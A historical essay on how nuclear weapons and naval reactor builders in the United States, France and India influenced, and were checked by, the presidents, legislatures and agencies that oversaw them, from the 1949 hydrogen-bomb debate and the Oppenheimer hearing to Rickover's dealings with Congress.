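Under the Atomic Energy Act of 1946, the Atomic Energy Commission took over the Manhattan Project's plants, laboratories and weapons. The President appointed its five members with the Senate's consent. The Commission owned all fissionable material, the uranium and plutonium that can sustain a chain reaction, and nearly every facility that could produce it in quantity. It therefore held delivery authority over American nuclear weapons.

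The President held most of the policy authority. At least once a year he had to set the quantity of fissionable material and expressly consent to weapons production, and he could direct the Commission to deliver weapons to the armed forces. A Military Liaison Committee could take a dispute with the Commission to the service secretaries, and either secretary could take it to the President. However, as the website The President and the Bomb points out, Congress wrote nothing in the Act about the use of the weapons.

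The Act also created a General Advisory Committee of nine civilians, which could advise the Commission on "scientific and technical matters" but had no power to make decisions. Oppenheimer chaired it, and the early members included Conant, Fermi, Seaborg and the physicist Isidor Rabi, so the agency that took over the bomb was taking advice from men who had also advised on the first one.

Congress created a Joint Committee on Atomic Energy of nine senators and nine representatives. All atomic legislation went through it, and the Commission had to keep it "fully and currently informed". The Congressional Research Service, in *9/11 Commission Recommendations*, calls it the only permanent joint committee of modern times with power over legislation. The committee gave Congress the knowledge of atomic energy it had lacked during the war. But a committee that deals with one technology for years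 can become its advocate, as Don K. Price warned. This one later became an important protector of Hyman Rickover, who ran the Navy's reactor programme.

### The advisers' case against the hydrogen bomb

Truman announced on 23 September 1949 that the Soviet Union had exploded an atomic bomb. On 5 October, Lewis Strauss, a financier and one of the five commissioners, sent the chairman, David Lilienthal, a memorandum urging an all-out effort to build a hydrogen bomb, then known as the Super. According to Time's *THE ATOM*, Strauss also wanted the Commission to consult its scientific advisers. Eight of the nine advisers met on 29 and 30 October. The ninth, Seaborg, was in Europe.

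The Super would use the heat of an ordinary atomic bomb to start fusion in deuterium, a cheap form of hydrogen, probably with some tritium, a rarer form, to help it ignite. If ignition worked, designers could make the explosion larger by adding deuterium, limited only by the means of delivery. The General Advisory Committee (1949) thought a determined effort had a better than even chance of producing the weapon within five years. It also warned that only a full test would show whether a design worked. The government therefore had to decide whether to build the bomb before it could know whether the bomb was possible.

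Six of the advisers described a weapon with 100 to 1,000 times the energy of existing bombs but only 20 to 100 times the area of damage. The radius of blast damage grows roughly with the cube root of the energy, so the area grows with the energy to the power of two-thirds (100^(2/3) is about 22, and 1,000^(2/3) is 100). A Super with the energy of a thousand atomic bombs would thus devastate about as much ground as a hundred atomic bombs spaced well apart. The advisers could not say whether the Super or atomic bombs would cost less for the area destroyed. They recommended making more fissionable material and adapting atomic bombs for use on the battlefield.

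The committee based its moral argument on the same facts. No military target was large enough to need such an explosion, so the weapon was useful mainly against whole cities and regions. The committee wrote that its use would carry "much further than the atomic bomb itself the policy of exterminating civilian populations". All eight members opposed an all-out programme, but they disagreed about how firmly to renounce the weapon. Oppenheimer, Conant and four others wanted an unqualified commitment never to make it. Fermi and Rabi called it "necessarily an evil thing considered in any light", but wanted American restraint to depend on a similar Soviet pledge. Both groups believed that the existing stock of atomic bombs would be enough to retaliate if the Soviets built and used a Super.

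Oppenheimer and Fermi had belonged to the panel that in 1945 disclaimed any special competence in the political and military problems of atomic power. Now they were using a technical committee to give advice about genocide, diplomacy and world opinion. The Commission had to some extent invited this advice by asking them whether to begin an all-out effort, and few people outside the committee could have explained why the weapon's explosive power had no upper limit. But the committee's hope that American restraint would set an example was a political judgement that physics could not settle.

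### A divided Commission and an impatient Congress

The commissioners would normally have decided on a new type of weapon themselves, after consulting the Defense Department. This time they referred the question to Truman in a memorandum of 9 November (forwarded by Lilienthal 1949, printed in *Foreign Relations of the United States, 1949*). They also gave him advice, because they felt their role "should be more than that of experts" on cost and feasibility.

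Lilienthal, Sumner Pike and Henry Smyth, the physicist who had written the official account of the Manhattan Project, recommended against building the bomb. Lilienthal thought that building it would contradict the administration's efforts for peace and deepen a public illusion that atomic weapons offered cheap security. Smyth argued that a decision not to build would be easier to reverse than one to go ahead. Gordon Dean and Strauss wanted to approach Moscow secretly about international control and, if that failed, to build the weapon, provided the Defense Department agreed. Dean objected to renouncing the weapon before anyone had properly judged its military value.

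In *Letter to President Harry S Truman*, Strauss (1949) set out the division of labour more clearly than any of his colleagues. He wrote that the Commission was competent to advise on feasibility, timing, the use of fissionable material and the weapon's characteristics. Its military value was a matter for the Defense Department, and the diplomatic effects for the State Department. He then gave his own opinion on both, arguing that Moscow would not believe an American renunciation and that reversing it during a crisis might look like a declaration of hostile intent. He also reminded Truman that in 1945 the Scientific Panel, which included some of the present advisers, had recommended research on the same reaction.

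Other builders were already working through Congress. Herbert York, the first director of the Livermore weapons laboratory, listed the hydrogen bomb's main advocates in *The Debate over the Hydrogen Bomb* (Scientific American, 1975). They included Edward Teller, who had pursued the idea since the war; Ernest Lawrence, who ran the radiation laboratory at Berkeley; Lawrence's colleague Luis Alvarez; and Strauss. Their allies at the Joint Committee were its chairman, Senator Brien McMahon, and its staff director, William Borden. A subcommittee visited Berkeley and Los Alamos and returned eager for an immediate programme. The commissioners told Truman that several scientists had become "missionaries for the project" and that others equally distinguished opposed it.

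This lobbying certainly affected the timing. The commissioners cited McMahon's plans for early committee action as a reason the President had to decide soon. McMahon then argued for the bomb in what he called his longest letter to Truman. The Joint Chiefs of Staff (1949) advised on 23 November that it would be "intolerable" for the Soviet Union to possess the weapon while the United States did not.

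### Truman's decision

Truman had meanwhile sought advice from a special committee of the National Security Council, made up of Lilienthal, Secretary of State Dean Acheson and Secretary of Defense Louis Johnson. Johnson favoured the bomb and Lilienthal opposed it, so Acheson's view was likely to prevail. The three men saw the difficulty that the scientists had identified. In a passage of their paper reproduced in *NSC 68*, they asked whether a programme to determine feasibility "prejudges the more fundamental decisions". They recommended the programme anyway, together with a review of national strategy.

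On 31 January 1950 they took their report to Truman, who approved it in a meeting that lasted seven minutes, according to Lilienthal's journal. In a letter in his *President's Secretary's Files*, Truman (1950) told Lilienthal to determine whether the weapon was technically feasible, and left the Commission and the Defense Department to set the scale and pace of the work jointly. Truman's *Statement by the President on the Hydrogen Bomb* (1950) announced that the Commission would continue its work on all atomic weapons, including the hydrogen bomb. The strategic review, which covered the larger questions, came after the programme was already under way. In March Truman told the Commission to prepare for production.

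Formally, this was a clear victory for an overseer, since Truman overruled three of the five commissioners and all the scientific advisers who had reported. He could do so partly because the builders gave him conflicting advice, so he had an expert case for either choice. The commissioners had warned that an all-out programme might fail without support from leading scientists. That dependence would have given the builders something close to a veto, but they did not use it. Fermi went back to Los Alamos to work on the calculations, and the United States tested its first full hydrogen device in November 1952.

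Truman had less freedom to refuse than the formal record suggests. Refusing would have set him against the Joint Chiefs and the leaders of the Joint Committee only months after the Soviet test. He would probably have approved the bomb even without Teller or Lawrence, though perhaps later and with more time for the strategic review.

York concluded that the advisers were basically correct, because the United States could have waited without serious danger. Both countries had begun high-priority programmes at about the same time, and American fission weapons would have covered a delay. But Andrei Sakharov, who helped design the Soviet bomb, wrote in his memoirs that Stalin's government would have taken American restraint as either a trick or stupidity. York's argument could still hold if Sakharov was right, because it depends on how dangerous a delay would have been, not on Soviet goodwill.

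### The Oppenheimer hearing

Teller was unhappy with the pace of work at Los Alamos and, as Galison and Bernstein recount in *In any light*, lobbied for a second weapons laboratory. It opened at Livermore, California, in 1952. Oppenheimer left the General Advisory Committee the same year but kept a consultant's contract and continued to call for public discussion of nuclear weapons. Strauss became chairman of the Commission in 1953. He was already President Eisenhower's special adviser on atomic energy, so he now both ran the agency that built the weapons and advised the President about them.

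That November, Borden wrote to the FBI that Oppenheimer was probably a Soviet agent. In December the Commission suspended Oppenheimer's security clearance, and a hearing followed in April and May 1954. *The Ruin of J. Robert Oppenheimer* (McMillan, 2018) traces the hearing to a group around Strauss that included Borden, Teller and J. Edgar Hoover, the FBI's director. Most of the charges concerned Oppenheimer's left-wing associations before and during the war and a false story he had told security officers. Another concerned his opposition to the hydrogen bomb.

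The Commission's lawyer, Roger Robb, used the 1949 report against Oppenheimer in cross-examination, although Oppenheimer's committee had written it to answer a question from the Commission. In the exchange printed in Time's *National Affairs*, Robb asked whether the annex Oppenheimer signed had said that a super bomb should never be produced, and Oppenheimer agreed that it had.

Rabi told the board that the government had a much simpler remedy: "if you don't want to consult the guy, you don't consult him" (transcript in Polenberg 2002, *In the Matter of J. Robert Oppenheimer*). His remark distinguishes an overseer's right to ignore an adviser from a power to punish one. Oppenheimer's contract was due to expire at the end of June in any case. The board found him loyal but recommended, by two votes to one, against restoring his clearance, partly because of his conduct over the hydrogen bomb.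 The Commission agreed by four to one, with Smyth dissenting, though its majority relied on his associations and character. The Energy Secretary voided the decision in 2022.

Even Teller, who had testified against Oppenheimer, saw what the case implied for other advisers. In July 1954 he wrote to Strauss that it had been a "grave mistake" to imply that a man's opinion could make him a security risk. According to the endnotes of *Brotherhood of the Bomb*, Gregg Herken's history of Oppenheimer, Lawrence and Teller, Strauss and Robb dissuaded Teller from publishing an explanation.

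Nobody can count the scientists who kept their doubts to themselves after the hearing, but it did not silence everyone who had opposed the bomb. Rabi, who had signed the more severe of the two annexes, chaired the General Advisory Committee at the time and went on advising Eisenhower. The hearing's effect on Eisenhower's sources of advice is easier to see, because for the next three years he heard about nuclear weapons largely from Strauss and scientists whom Strauss favoured.

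### "Clean" bombs, 1957

By 1957 public fear of radioactive fallout had made a nuclear test ban a serious diplomatic possibility, and American negotiators were discussing a suspension with the Soviet Union. In June, Lawrence, Teller and their Livermore colleague Mark Mills testified to members of the Joint Committee. Representative Sterling Cole told Strauss about their testimony and their plan to see the President, according to endnotes in *Brotherhood of the Bomb*. Strauss took the three men to the White House on 24 June.

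The three scientists told Eisenhower that with a few more years of testing they could make bombs with almost no fallout, and that a test ban would prevent this. Senator Henry Jackson had heard much the same on a visit to Livermore, where the scientists hoped to make their weapons "almost like Ivory Soap, but not quite". Eisenhower was impressed and repeated the argument to reporters two days later.

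The June meeting's effect did not last long. In August 1957 the United States offered a conditional suspension of up to two years. That autumn the Soviet Union launched Sputnik, the first artificial satellite, and Eisenhower appointed James Killian, the president of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, as his full-time science adviser. Killian argued that further testing would help the Soviet weapons programme more than the American one. In reply, Strauss cited the laboratories' experts, Teller and Lawrence, who thought that monitoring a ban would take dozens of inspection stations in the Soviet Union, not the eight or twelve that the American negotiator had in mind. Eisenhower now had conflicting advice from two groups of scientists, and an American suspension of tests began on 31 October 1958. The June meeting may have delayed the test ban by some months, but it probably did little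 more.

The clean bomb is also an example of builders trying to set requirements. In July 1958 the commissioners agreed to renew their efforts to persuade the Defense Department to ask for more clean weapons. As the customer, the department would normally have told the builders what it needed, but here the builders were trying to increase demand for a product that helped to justify continued testing.

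### The laboratory directors and President Carter, 1978

Twenty years later the laboratories' main argument was about reliability. President Carter wanted a treaty banning all nuclear tests, and *Comprehensive Contradiction* (Leonard, 2012) reports that the negotiators had agreed on 90 to 95 per cent of the text by the end of 1977. The directors of the two design laboratories, Harold Agnew of Los Alamos and Roger Batzel of Livermore, said that without tests they could not stay confident that stockpiled weapons would work.

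Energy Secretary James Schlesinger, whose department now owned the laboratories, arranged for both men to see Carter for almost two hours. Agnew later told the interviewer Mulkin, in *The View from San Diego*, that there was "no question in my mind that Roger and I turned Carter around". As evidence, he cited the number of enemies they had made on the other side. This shows that opponents blamed them, but not that they changed Carter's mind.

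Others had been working against the treaty for more than a year. The Joint Chiefs of Staff opposed a ban in March 1977, according to their *Summary of JCS Positions and Statements on Nuclear Testing* (1980). Kincade's *Banning nuclear tests*, in discussing the administration's hesitation, also lists doubts that the Senate would ratify a treaty, disagreement among scientists and vigorous lobbying by opponents of arms control. According to Leonard, Carter began to change his position in May 1978.

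The laboratory directors also had influence through the ban's other opponents. Both directors had testified at U.S. Senate (1977) hearings and written to a sympathetic congressman, Jack Kemp. On 2 May 1978 General David Jones told a White House meeting that the Joint Chiefs opposed a ban because of doubts about verification and the directors' opinion on reliability. The meeting's record, the National Security Council's *Summary of Conclusions* (1978), shows that officials then decided to ask the directors about a treaty of limited duration. The Joint Chiefs could object on their own authority, but they needed the laboratories for the technical part of their case.

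The technical advice also reflected concern for the laboratories. Schlesinger (1978), in a memorandum to Carter's national security adviser, preferred a three-year treaty because it would delay "the loss of weapons design capability". He added that it would be hard to persuade good people to stay. He considered a defect in a critical weapon unlikely but still thought the risk noticeable. In August Norris Bradbury, a former director of Los Alamos, and two other weapons experts wrote to Carter that the country could keep its stockpile reliable without nuclear tests. By then the administration was retreating to a short treaty, and the three negotiating countries never signed a treaty.

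Agnew and Batzel probably helped change the outcome, but a single meeting is unlikely to have caused the change. They gave the treaty's opponents an argument that Carter could not easily test for himself, and the military and the Senate made that argument hard for him to ignore.

In his interview, Agnew also describes builders strengthening political control. Around 1960 he and others wanted electronic locks on American warheads so that no one who seized them, including an ally hosting them, could set them off. The armed forces resisted because they wanted full control of the weapons. Agnew took the case to President Kennedy, and the government installed the locks. A strict rule confining builders to technical matters might have kept the proposal from reaching the President.

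### France and India: agencies ahead of their governments

France's atomic agency, the Commissariat à l'énergie atomique, prepared a bomb for years while successive governments avoided saying whether they wanted one, whereas American presidents knew they were deciding about weapons. Lawrence Scheinman's *Atomic Energy Policy in France under the Fourth Republic* (1965) is the classic account. The agency, founded in 1945, had unusual financial and administrative freedom and answered directly to the prime minister. But France had about twenty governments between 1946 and 1958, so few prime ministers lasted long enough to supervise it.

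In 1952 the French parliament approved a five-year plan for reactors that would produce plutonium. The government presented the plan as civilian, but deputies rejected a Communist amendment that would have ruled out military use. In December 1954 Prime Minister Pierre Mendès France held a large meeting on the bomb, and those present later disagreed about whether he had authorised one. The atomic agency soon set up a secret office for weapons work under an army officer. The next prime minister, Edgar Faure, announced in April 1955 that France would not build a bomb, but a month later ministers secretly agreed to pass defence money to the agency. In April 1958 Félix Gaillard became the first prime minister to sign an order to prepare a test, planned for early 1960.

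Scheinman concluded that a small group of administrators, officers and politicians centred on the agency set the direction, and that governments and parliament mostly followed. Later historians, with better access to the archives, credit Mendès France with a more deliberate choice. Even on Scheinman's account, nobody deceived the politicians. Several ministers supported the work, and others found it convenient to keep the option without defending it in public. By the time Gaillard signed, France had the plutonium, the design team and a budget, and refusing would have meant dismantling an existing programme.

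India's atomic agency answered to fewer people and had even more freedom. The physicist Homi Bhabha ran it from 1948 until his death in 1966 and reported directly to Jawaharlal Nehru, the prime minister. Itty Abraham's *The Making of the Indian Atomic Bomb* (1998) and George Perkovich's *India's Nuclear Bomb* (1999) both recount a 1948 parliamentary debate in which a member questioned the agency's secrecy and Nehru conceded that he did not know how to distinguish peaceful from military atomic work. Under Bhabha, the agency built a plant to separate plutonium, which could be used in future power reactors or in bombs.

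Eight days after China's first nuclear test, in October 1964, Bhabha said on national radio that fifty atomic bombs would cost India about 100 million rupees, or roughly $21 million. He based the estimate on American figures for explosives alone, leaving out reactors, aircraft and other costs. The new prime minister, Lal Bahadur Shastri, opposed building a bomb but had no independent experts to challenge Bhabha's estimate. He agreed to research on nuclear explosives for peaceful purposes such as excavation. Because a peaceful explosive and a bomb depend on nearly the same physics, this compromise allowed most of the weapons work he had meant to refuse.

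Bhabha's successor, Vikram Sarabhai, tried to stop the project. Perkovich describes how a group under the physicist Raja Ramanna nevertheless resumed design work in the late 1960s without the prime minister's formal approval. Indira Gandhi gave permission to build a device in 1972 and approved its test in May 1974, after discussions with a handful of scientists and advisers. The defence and foreign ministers had no real part in the decision. According to Ramanna's memoirs, two of Gandhi's closest advisers had doubts about the test, but she overruled them.

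Abraham gives more weight to the agency's need for a success, since it had promised large amounts of nuclear electricity and produced little. Perkovich also stresses the scientists' initiative, but he shows that prime ministers held back for moral and economic reasons. Gandhi made a real choice, because she could have refused the test and she did not build an arsenal after it. But the scientists had kept the option open when the head of their agency wanted to close it.

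### When politicians meddle in the building

The French and Indian agencies had extensive autonomy and built working devices. In *Achieving Nuclear Ambitions* (2012), the political scientist Jacques Hymans studied what happens when builders lack that autonomy. By his count, seven countries began dedicated nuclear weapons projects before 1970, and all succeeded, after about seven years on average. Of the ten that began after 1970, only three had succeeded by 2012, and those took about seventeen years.

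Hymans attributes much of the difference to management. In states with weak institutions, leaders tend to treat scientists as personal servants. They set impossible deadlines, reward loyalty over competence and punish bad news, so scientists conceal problems and lose the professional standards that would have caught them. Saddam Hussein's Iraq is his main case. The regime jailed one of its leading nuclear scientists and later pressed the programme for quick results. Despite great expense, Iraq had no bomb when war came in 1991. In China, by contrast, senior officials protected the weapons scientists from the worst of Mao's political campaigns.

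One objection is that building a bomb became harder for other reasons. After 1970 the Non-Proliferation Treaty and export controls restricted supplies, Israel bombed an Iraqi reactor, and many of the countries still trying had less industry. Hymans replies that outside pressure can't explain how badly some well-funded programmes used their resources. Seventeen projects are too few to separate these causes with confidence, but the Iraqi case shows how political interference can ruin technical work. The finding supports giving builders firm authority over how a project is carried out, but not over whether a country should have the weapon. In Hymans's successful cases, the builders' autonomy sometimes extended to that decision as well.

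### The five decisions in three countries

| Decision | United States, hydrogen bomb and testing | France to 1958 | India to 1974 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whether to build | Truman, against his official advisers | The agency and its allies in practice; Gaillard formally, and late | Gandhi formally; the scientists had prepared the device |
| What it must do | Mostly the laboratories, with military advice | Mostly the agency, with the army | The scientists, within Shastri's "peaceful" limit |
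| How to build it | The Commission and its laboratories | The agency | The agency |
| Whether and how to use it | The President | Left open | Gandhi, who approved one test and no arsenal |
| When to stop | Presidents, under strong influence from the laboratories | No government forced the question | Sarabhai tried to stop the work and failed |

The 1946 Act worked best on the decision to build. It required the president's consent to weapons production, and the commissioners recognised that the hydrogen bomb was too important for them to decide on themselves. It worked less well on the decision to stop testing, because the people who could say whether the weapons would remain reliable worked for laboratories that depended on testing them. Eisenhower overcame this in 1958 by finding scientists outside the Commission. Carter had such scientists too, but faced stronger opposition in the Senate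 and the armed forces.

French and Indian leaders had the same right to decide as Truman but much less help in using it. Neither country had an equivalent of the Joint Committee or a rival group of experts with access to the programme, and their leaders often preferred not to ask questions. The American arrangement had a different problem, which showed in 1954 when the Commission punished an adviser partly for his advice. By then the Commission also shared responsibility with the Navy for a reactor programme whose chief held a post in both organisations and had loyal supporters in Congress.

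## Naval nuclear propulsion, 1949 to 2026: strong technical authority with a political following

In 1946 the US Navy sent Captain Hyman Rickover, an engineering officer, to Oak Ridge, Tennessee, to learn how reactors worked. By 1949 he was running a joint programme of the Navy and the Atomic Energy Commission to put one in a submarine, and he ran it until 1982. In his reactors, water under pressure carries heat from the core to a steam generator, where it boils a separate loop of water, and the steam drives the turbines. The first nuclear submarine, the *Nautilus*, went to sea in January 1955. Its engines needed no air, so it could travel submerged at full speed until its fuel ran out. Rickover held delivery authority over naval reactors for three decades, whereas Groves had held it over the atomic bomb for four years. He also gained great influence over which ships the Navy bought, though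 that was never part of his job.

Much of the evidence comes from historians whom Rickover invited. Hewlett and Duncan (1974), in *Nuclear Navy*, recall that he urged them to write the programme's history. They ended it at 1962 because the later quarrels were too recent. Duncan (1990) continued the history in *Rickover and the Nuclear Navy*, working from Rickover's offices, and concluded that he was "a great man". Duncan had full access to the files and describes Rickover's defeats and dealings with Congress in detail, which makes the book more useful as a record of events than as a judgement of them.

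### One office with two posts

The Commission was responsible for designing naval reactors and keeping them safe, and the Navy was responsible for its ships. Rickover held a post in each. He headed the Commission's naval reactors branch and was also assistant chief for nuclear propulsion in the Bureau of Ships, which designed and bought the Navy's vessels. A single staff, known as Naval Reactors, served him in both posts. Its Washington office had 126 people in late 1957, and outsiders could not easily tell which were civilians or which agency paid them. A 1982 review of a Rickover biography in The New York Review of Books notes that this arrangement let Rickover have the Commission prod the Navy and then shape the Navy's reply.

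Rickover's Commission post also gave him power over ships at sea. As an engineering officer he had no command over their captains, but as a Commission official he had a duty to make sure that reactor crews were competent, and his staff used that duty to examine them. When the fleet grew too large for his staff, boards of fleet officers took over, but Rickover chose every member. At least once a year, four officers boarded each nuclear submarine, read its records for hours and watched the crew handle staged emergencies, such as a sudden reactor shutdown under water. They questioned sailors individually and crawled beneath the machinery with a flashlight. A captain whose ship had got worse had to write to Rickover to explain the failure and commit to specific remedies.

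Naval Reactors controlled the earlier stages just as closely. Westinghouse and General Electric each ran a laboratory that took its assignments only from Rickover's office, and he insisted that his own engineers, not the contractors, make the technical decisions. For the *Nautilus* and several later designs, the program built a complete working reactor on land so that faults could be found before a crew depended on the ship. Rickover's representatives in the shipyards reported to him every week, and his audit teams would not have dinner with the people they were checking. In 1965, he took the design of a new submarine's propulsion plant away from Electric Boat and gave it to the Newport News yard because he was worried about costs and about depending on one supplier. Electric Boat had led the design work on every previous submarine propulsion plant.

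Rickover also interviewed every applicant for nuclear officer training himself. The interviews were notoriously abusive, and they probably explain little of the programme's success. Edward Beach, a submarine captain who admired Rickover, writes in the foreword to Duncan's book that the candidates had already passed a staff screening, and that those Rickover rejected were as good as those he accepted. According to the biography, Rickover rejected one young man after learning that the applicant's father was an enemy of his.

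Long tenure probably mattered more. Navy officers changed jobs every few years, but by the time Rickover left, his twenty division heads had averaged twenty years in the programme, so an engineer who approved a valve would probably still be there if it failed.

### Why this served reactor safety

By January 1982 the Navy's reactors had run for more than 2,300 reactor-years without a reactor accident or a release of radioactivity that harmed the public, according to Duncan. This is an excellent record, but it is too short to show an accident rate as low as the American regulators' limit of one meltdown in 10,000 reactor-years. If accidents happen at a constant rate, 2,300 accident-free reactor-years rule out, with 95 per cent confidence, only rates above about one in 770 reactor-years (3 ÷ 2,300, because e^−3 is about 5 per cent). Showing that the rate was within the regulators' limit would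 have taken about 30,000 accident-free reactor-years.

The many accidents on Soviet nuclear vessels over the same period are better evidence, although Soviet industry differed in many other ways. The best reason to credit Rickover's arrangement is that one can see how it would work. A single office was responsible for a reactor from the first drawing to the training of its crew, so it gained nothing by passing a problem on to the next stage. Rickover also asked his engineers for technical recommendations that ignored budget and schedule, then weighed cost and timing himself. This made it less likely that a deadline would push an immature design into construction, as happened with HS2.

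Naval Reactors enforced safety standards on machines it had designed itself, which gave it an obvious reason to be lenient. Rickover had a stronger reason to be strict, because he had made so many enemies in the Navy that, in Beach's view, even a small accident would have given them an excuse to get rid of him. A successor with more friends would be under less pressure to be strict.

It was also unclear where Rickover's responsibility ended. The submarine *Thresher* sank in April 1963 with 129 men aboard. Rickover's biographers report that he telephoned the head of the Bureau of Ships that evening to say that he had been responsible only for the propulsion system, which was formally correct. Four years later he defined his office's role in a new submarine much more broadly. Naval Reactors would be responsible for the whole propulsion plant and the layout of the engine room. It would also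 have to agree to any other part of the design that affected the plant's requirements, space or shielding, which covers a great deal of a submarine.

### How Congress kept him in his post

In 1951 and 1952 the Navy's selection boards passed Rickover over for promotion to rear admiral, which meant he would have to retire in 1953. The Senate, which must confirm such promotions, withheld approval of the Navy's whole promotion list. The Navy secretary then convened a special board, which chose him. Congress secured his promotion again in 1958 and 1973, the second time to full admiral. It also kept him in service past the normal retirement age, and from 1964 he served under two-year reappointments.

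Rickover worked hard for this support. He wrote to members of the key committees from submarines on their trials, in letters postmarked "At Sea, North Atlantic", and eventually bought a typewriter that could store text so that he could write them faster. Some submarines, which had traditionally been named after fish, were now named after congressmen who had supported him. Congress also had a better reason to like him in that his reactors worked when many defence projects did not, so dismissing him would have been hard to explain.

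The Navy thus lost the ordinary means of controlling a subordinate. Presidents could still let Rickover go at each reappointment after 1964, but for 18 years none did.

### The Los Angeles class

In 1964 Rickover wanted a faster attack submarine, the kind that hunts ships and other submarines, because the growth of the Soviet force alarmed him. He raised the idea with the House Appropriations Committee in March and a month later asked Electric Boat to start designing it. Then he approached Defense Secretary Robert McNamara, who was interested but would not commit. The Navy's submarine staff, who were entitled to decide what the submarine must do, were the last to consider it, and they agreed in July to request a study.

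McNamara's department wanted planners to study the threat and the available technology before settling on a design, under a procedure called concept formulation, or CONFORM. The resulting design had two reactors of a new, quieter type, propellers turning in opposite directions, lighter gears and a smaller crew. Its supporters expected it to be smaller, cheaper and faster than Rickover's submarine. Rickover called this "wishful thinking". The new reactor had run only on land, and the Navy had already tried counter-rotating propellers without success. These were sound engineering objections and well within his competence. But Duncan notes that CONFORM would also have reduced his office's influence over the design and timing of new submarines, which gave him another reason to oppose it.

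The Pentagon's analysts doubted that the Navy needed many more submarines of any kind. They liked to illustrate their method with missiles. If one missile has a 50 per cent chance of hitting a target, a second raises the chance to 75 per cent and a third only to about 87, so at some point another missile isn't worth its cost. In 1967 they applied the same principle to submarines and estimated that the Soviet Union would lose about 25 submarines for every one the Americans lost. McNamara limited the force to 69 nuclear attack submarines, only four more than Congress had already authorised. On 3 January 1968 Rickover learned that McNamara had also rejected the fast submarine.

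Two days later a Soviet submarine followed the carrier *Enterprise* in the Pacific and travelled much faster than the Americans had thought it could. Its class had entered service in 1958. Within three weeks Rickover and two aides were testifying to the House Armed Services Committee, alongside an intelligence officer with satellite photographs of Soviet shipyards. Two other committees soon heard much the same case. Senators were hostile when John Foster, the Pentagon's director of research, asked them for time to finish the CONFORM studies. The chief of naval operations, the Navy's senior officer, had meanwhile set up a panel of submarine experts on Rickover's recommendation, and the panel endorsed his design.

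Foster gave way in June 1968 and recommended what became the Los Angeles class. To make the submarines faster, the panel had looked for every possible way to save weight, and it accepted that they would not dive as deep as their predecessors. By 1985 Congress had paid for 48 boats of the class.

Foster made the decision on his own authority, and the Soviet submarine had given him a good independent reason to want speed. He might well have made the same choice without any hearings. But Rickover had spent four years developing one option, and the alternative still existed only on paper. As with the hypothetical dam, the engineering settled much of the requirement, because the size and power of the reactor plant largely determined how fast and how deep the submarine could go.

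Another of Rickover's vessels began without a customer. On a flight in November 1964, he questioned one of his engineers about deep-diving research craft and then set him to work on a nuclear-powered one. The Pentagon's research director approved the project and helped overcome resistance in the Navy. President Johnson announced it five months after the flight. Rickover named the vessel NR-1, after Naval Reactors.

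### Nuclear power by statute

The case for nuclear power was weaker for surface ships than for submarines. A nuclear submarine could do things that no other submarine could. A nuclear cruiser did much the same job as an oil-fired one, although it could steam at high speed for far longer without refuelling, and it cost more to build. Whether the extra endurance was worth the money depended on what else the Navy could buy, which was a question of policy.

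Rickover lost the first big argument, over McNamara's 1963 decision to build the carrier *John F. Kennedy* with oil-fired engines. McNamara compared the Navy to a farmer whose truck moves grain at 30 miles an hour and who has no reason to pay for one that does 80. Rickover and an aide, David Leighton, turned to the chairman of the Joint Committee on Atomic Energy, who held hearings. The committee sided with them, but McNamara built the oil-fired ship anyway, and bills to reverse his decision never had enough votes in the House. McNamara became more receptive after visiting one of Rickover's laboratories in 1964, where he saw plans for a carrier with two large reactors instead of four smaller ones. The two-reactor plant went into the *Nimitz*.

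Rickover's allies in Congress then tried to require nuclear ships by law. In 1966 the House Armed Services Committee, under Mendel Rivers of South Carolina, wrote into a bill that the defense secretary "shall proceed" with two nuclear-powered escort ships. The final law funded one of them and parts for the other, and let the President refuse if he told Congress that building the ship was not in the national interest. Congress used similar wording the next year. In early 1968 Johnson signed a letter refusing two of the escorts, but he never sent it, and his new defense secretary agreed to build them.

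The most ambitious law began in March 1974, when Congressman Bob Wilson, who was travelling with Rickover to San Diego, asked how he could help the programme. Rickover said a statement of national policy would help most. Two weeks later he told Wilson's subcommittee that Wilson had suggested such a policy and that he entirely agreed. The proposal was well timed, because the Arab oil embargo had just upset the Pentagon's cost comparisons. President Nixon reluctantly signed the policy into law that August as Title VIII of the annual defence bill. It made nuclear power the national policy for submarines, carriers and the warships that accompanied carriers. A president who wanted conventional engines in such a ship had to advise Congress that nuclear power was not in the national interest, and still had to supply a nuclear alternative.

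Admiral Elmo Zumwalt, chief of naval operations from 1970 to 1974, wanted a large number of ships to meet the growing Soviet navy, and he thought nuclear cruisers were the wrong way to build that fleet. The money for each one could have bought more than one cheaper ship. Zumwalt once said that the US Navy's enemies were the Soviet Union first and Rickover second.

Zumwalt's own earlier work did not entirely support him. In 1967 he had led a study of how many escorts the Navy needed, and added an analysis of nuclear power mainly to stop Rickover from obstructing the rest. The study found that nuclear and conventional ships of equal capability, escorting a nuclear carrier, differed so little in cost that the choice depended on military advantages nobody could quantify. It concluded that the Navy could justify between 14 and 18 nuclear escorts. The two admirals therefore disagreed less about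 the figures than about which wars to prepare for and how many ships they would take, which Rickover's expertise in reactors gave him no special authority to decide.

Rickover and his allies could win approval for particular ships, but they could not control the composition of the fleet for long. Presidents disliked Title VIII, the Senate thought nuclear ships too expensive, and in 1978 Congress replaced the law with much weaker wording. Jimmy Carter, who had served under Rickover as a young officer, vetoed a defence bill that year because it included another nuclear carrier. The Navy ended up with nine nuclear-powered cruisers and retired them all in the 1990s.

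### Rickover's defence and his removal

Rickover was open about having political allies. In 1966 he told Rivers's committee that Congress was elected, while the executive officials who decided what the Navy needed were appointed, apart from the president and vice president. He was proud to be a creature of Congress, which he believed had forced the Navy to accept nuclear propulsion. The Constitution gives Congress the power to provide and maintain a navy, so he could fairly say that he was obeying an overseer, though not the one his superiors wanted him to obey.

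He gave a second argument in May 1970, in testimony printed in the House Appropriations Committee's *Department of Defense Appropriations for 1971* (1970). He said modern problems were so complex that even members with 20 or 30 years' service had to ask for expert advice. He also thought that most officials left their jobs too soon to be answerable for anything, while he himself could never blame a predecessor. His own advice that day ranged from Soviet submarines and aircraft carriers to accounting standards and unrest on university campuses.

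Congresswoman Patricia Schroeder once asked Rickover how legislators should judge between experts. He replied that they should look at a witness's qualifications and record, but remember that an expert in one field might not be an expert in another. His own record was a very strong reason to trust him on reactors, but a much weaker reason to trust him on how many destroyers the country needed. He also usually spoke to committees that already agreed with him, in the kind of alliance that Price feared.

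Congress also depended on what Rickover chose to tell it. In his 1982 farewell testimony, he asked what difference it made whether the country had 100 nuclear submarines or 200, since it could already "sink everything in the oceans". The New York Review of Books asked where these views had been during the thirty years he had spent petitioning Congress for more.

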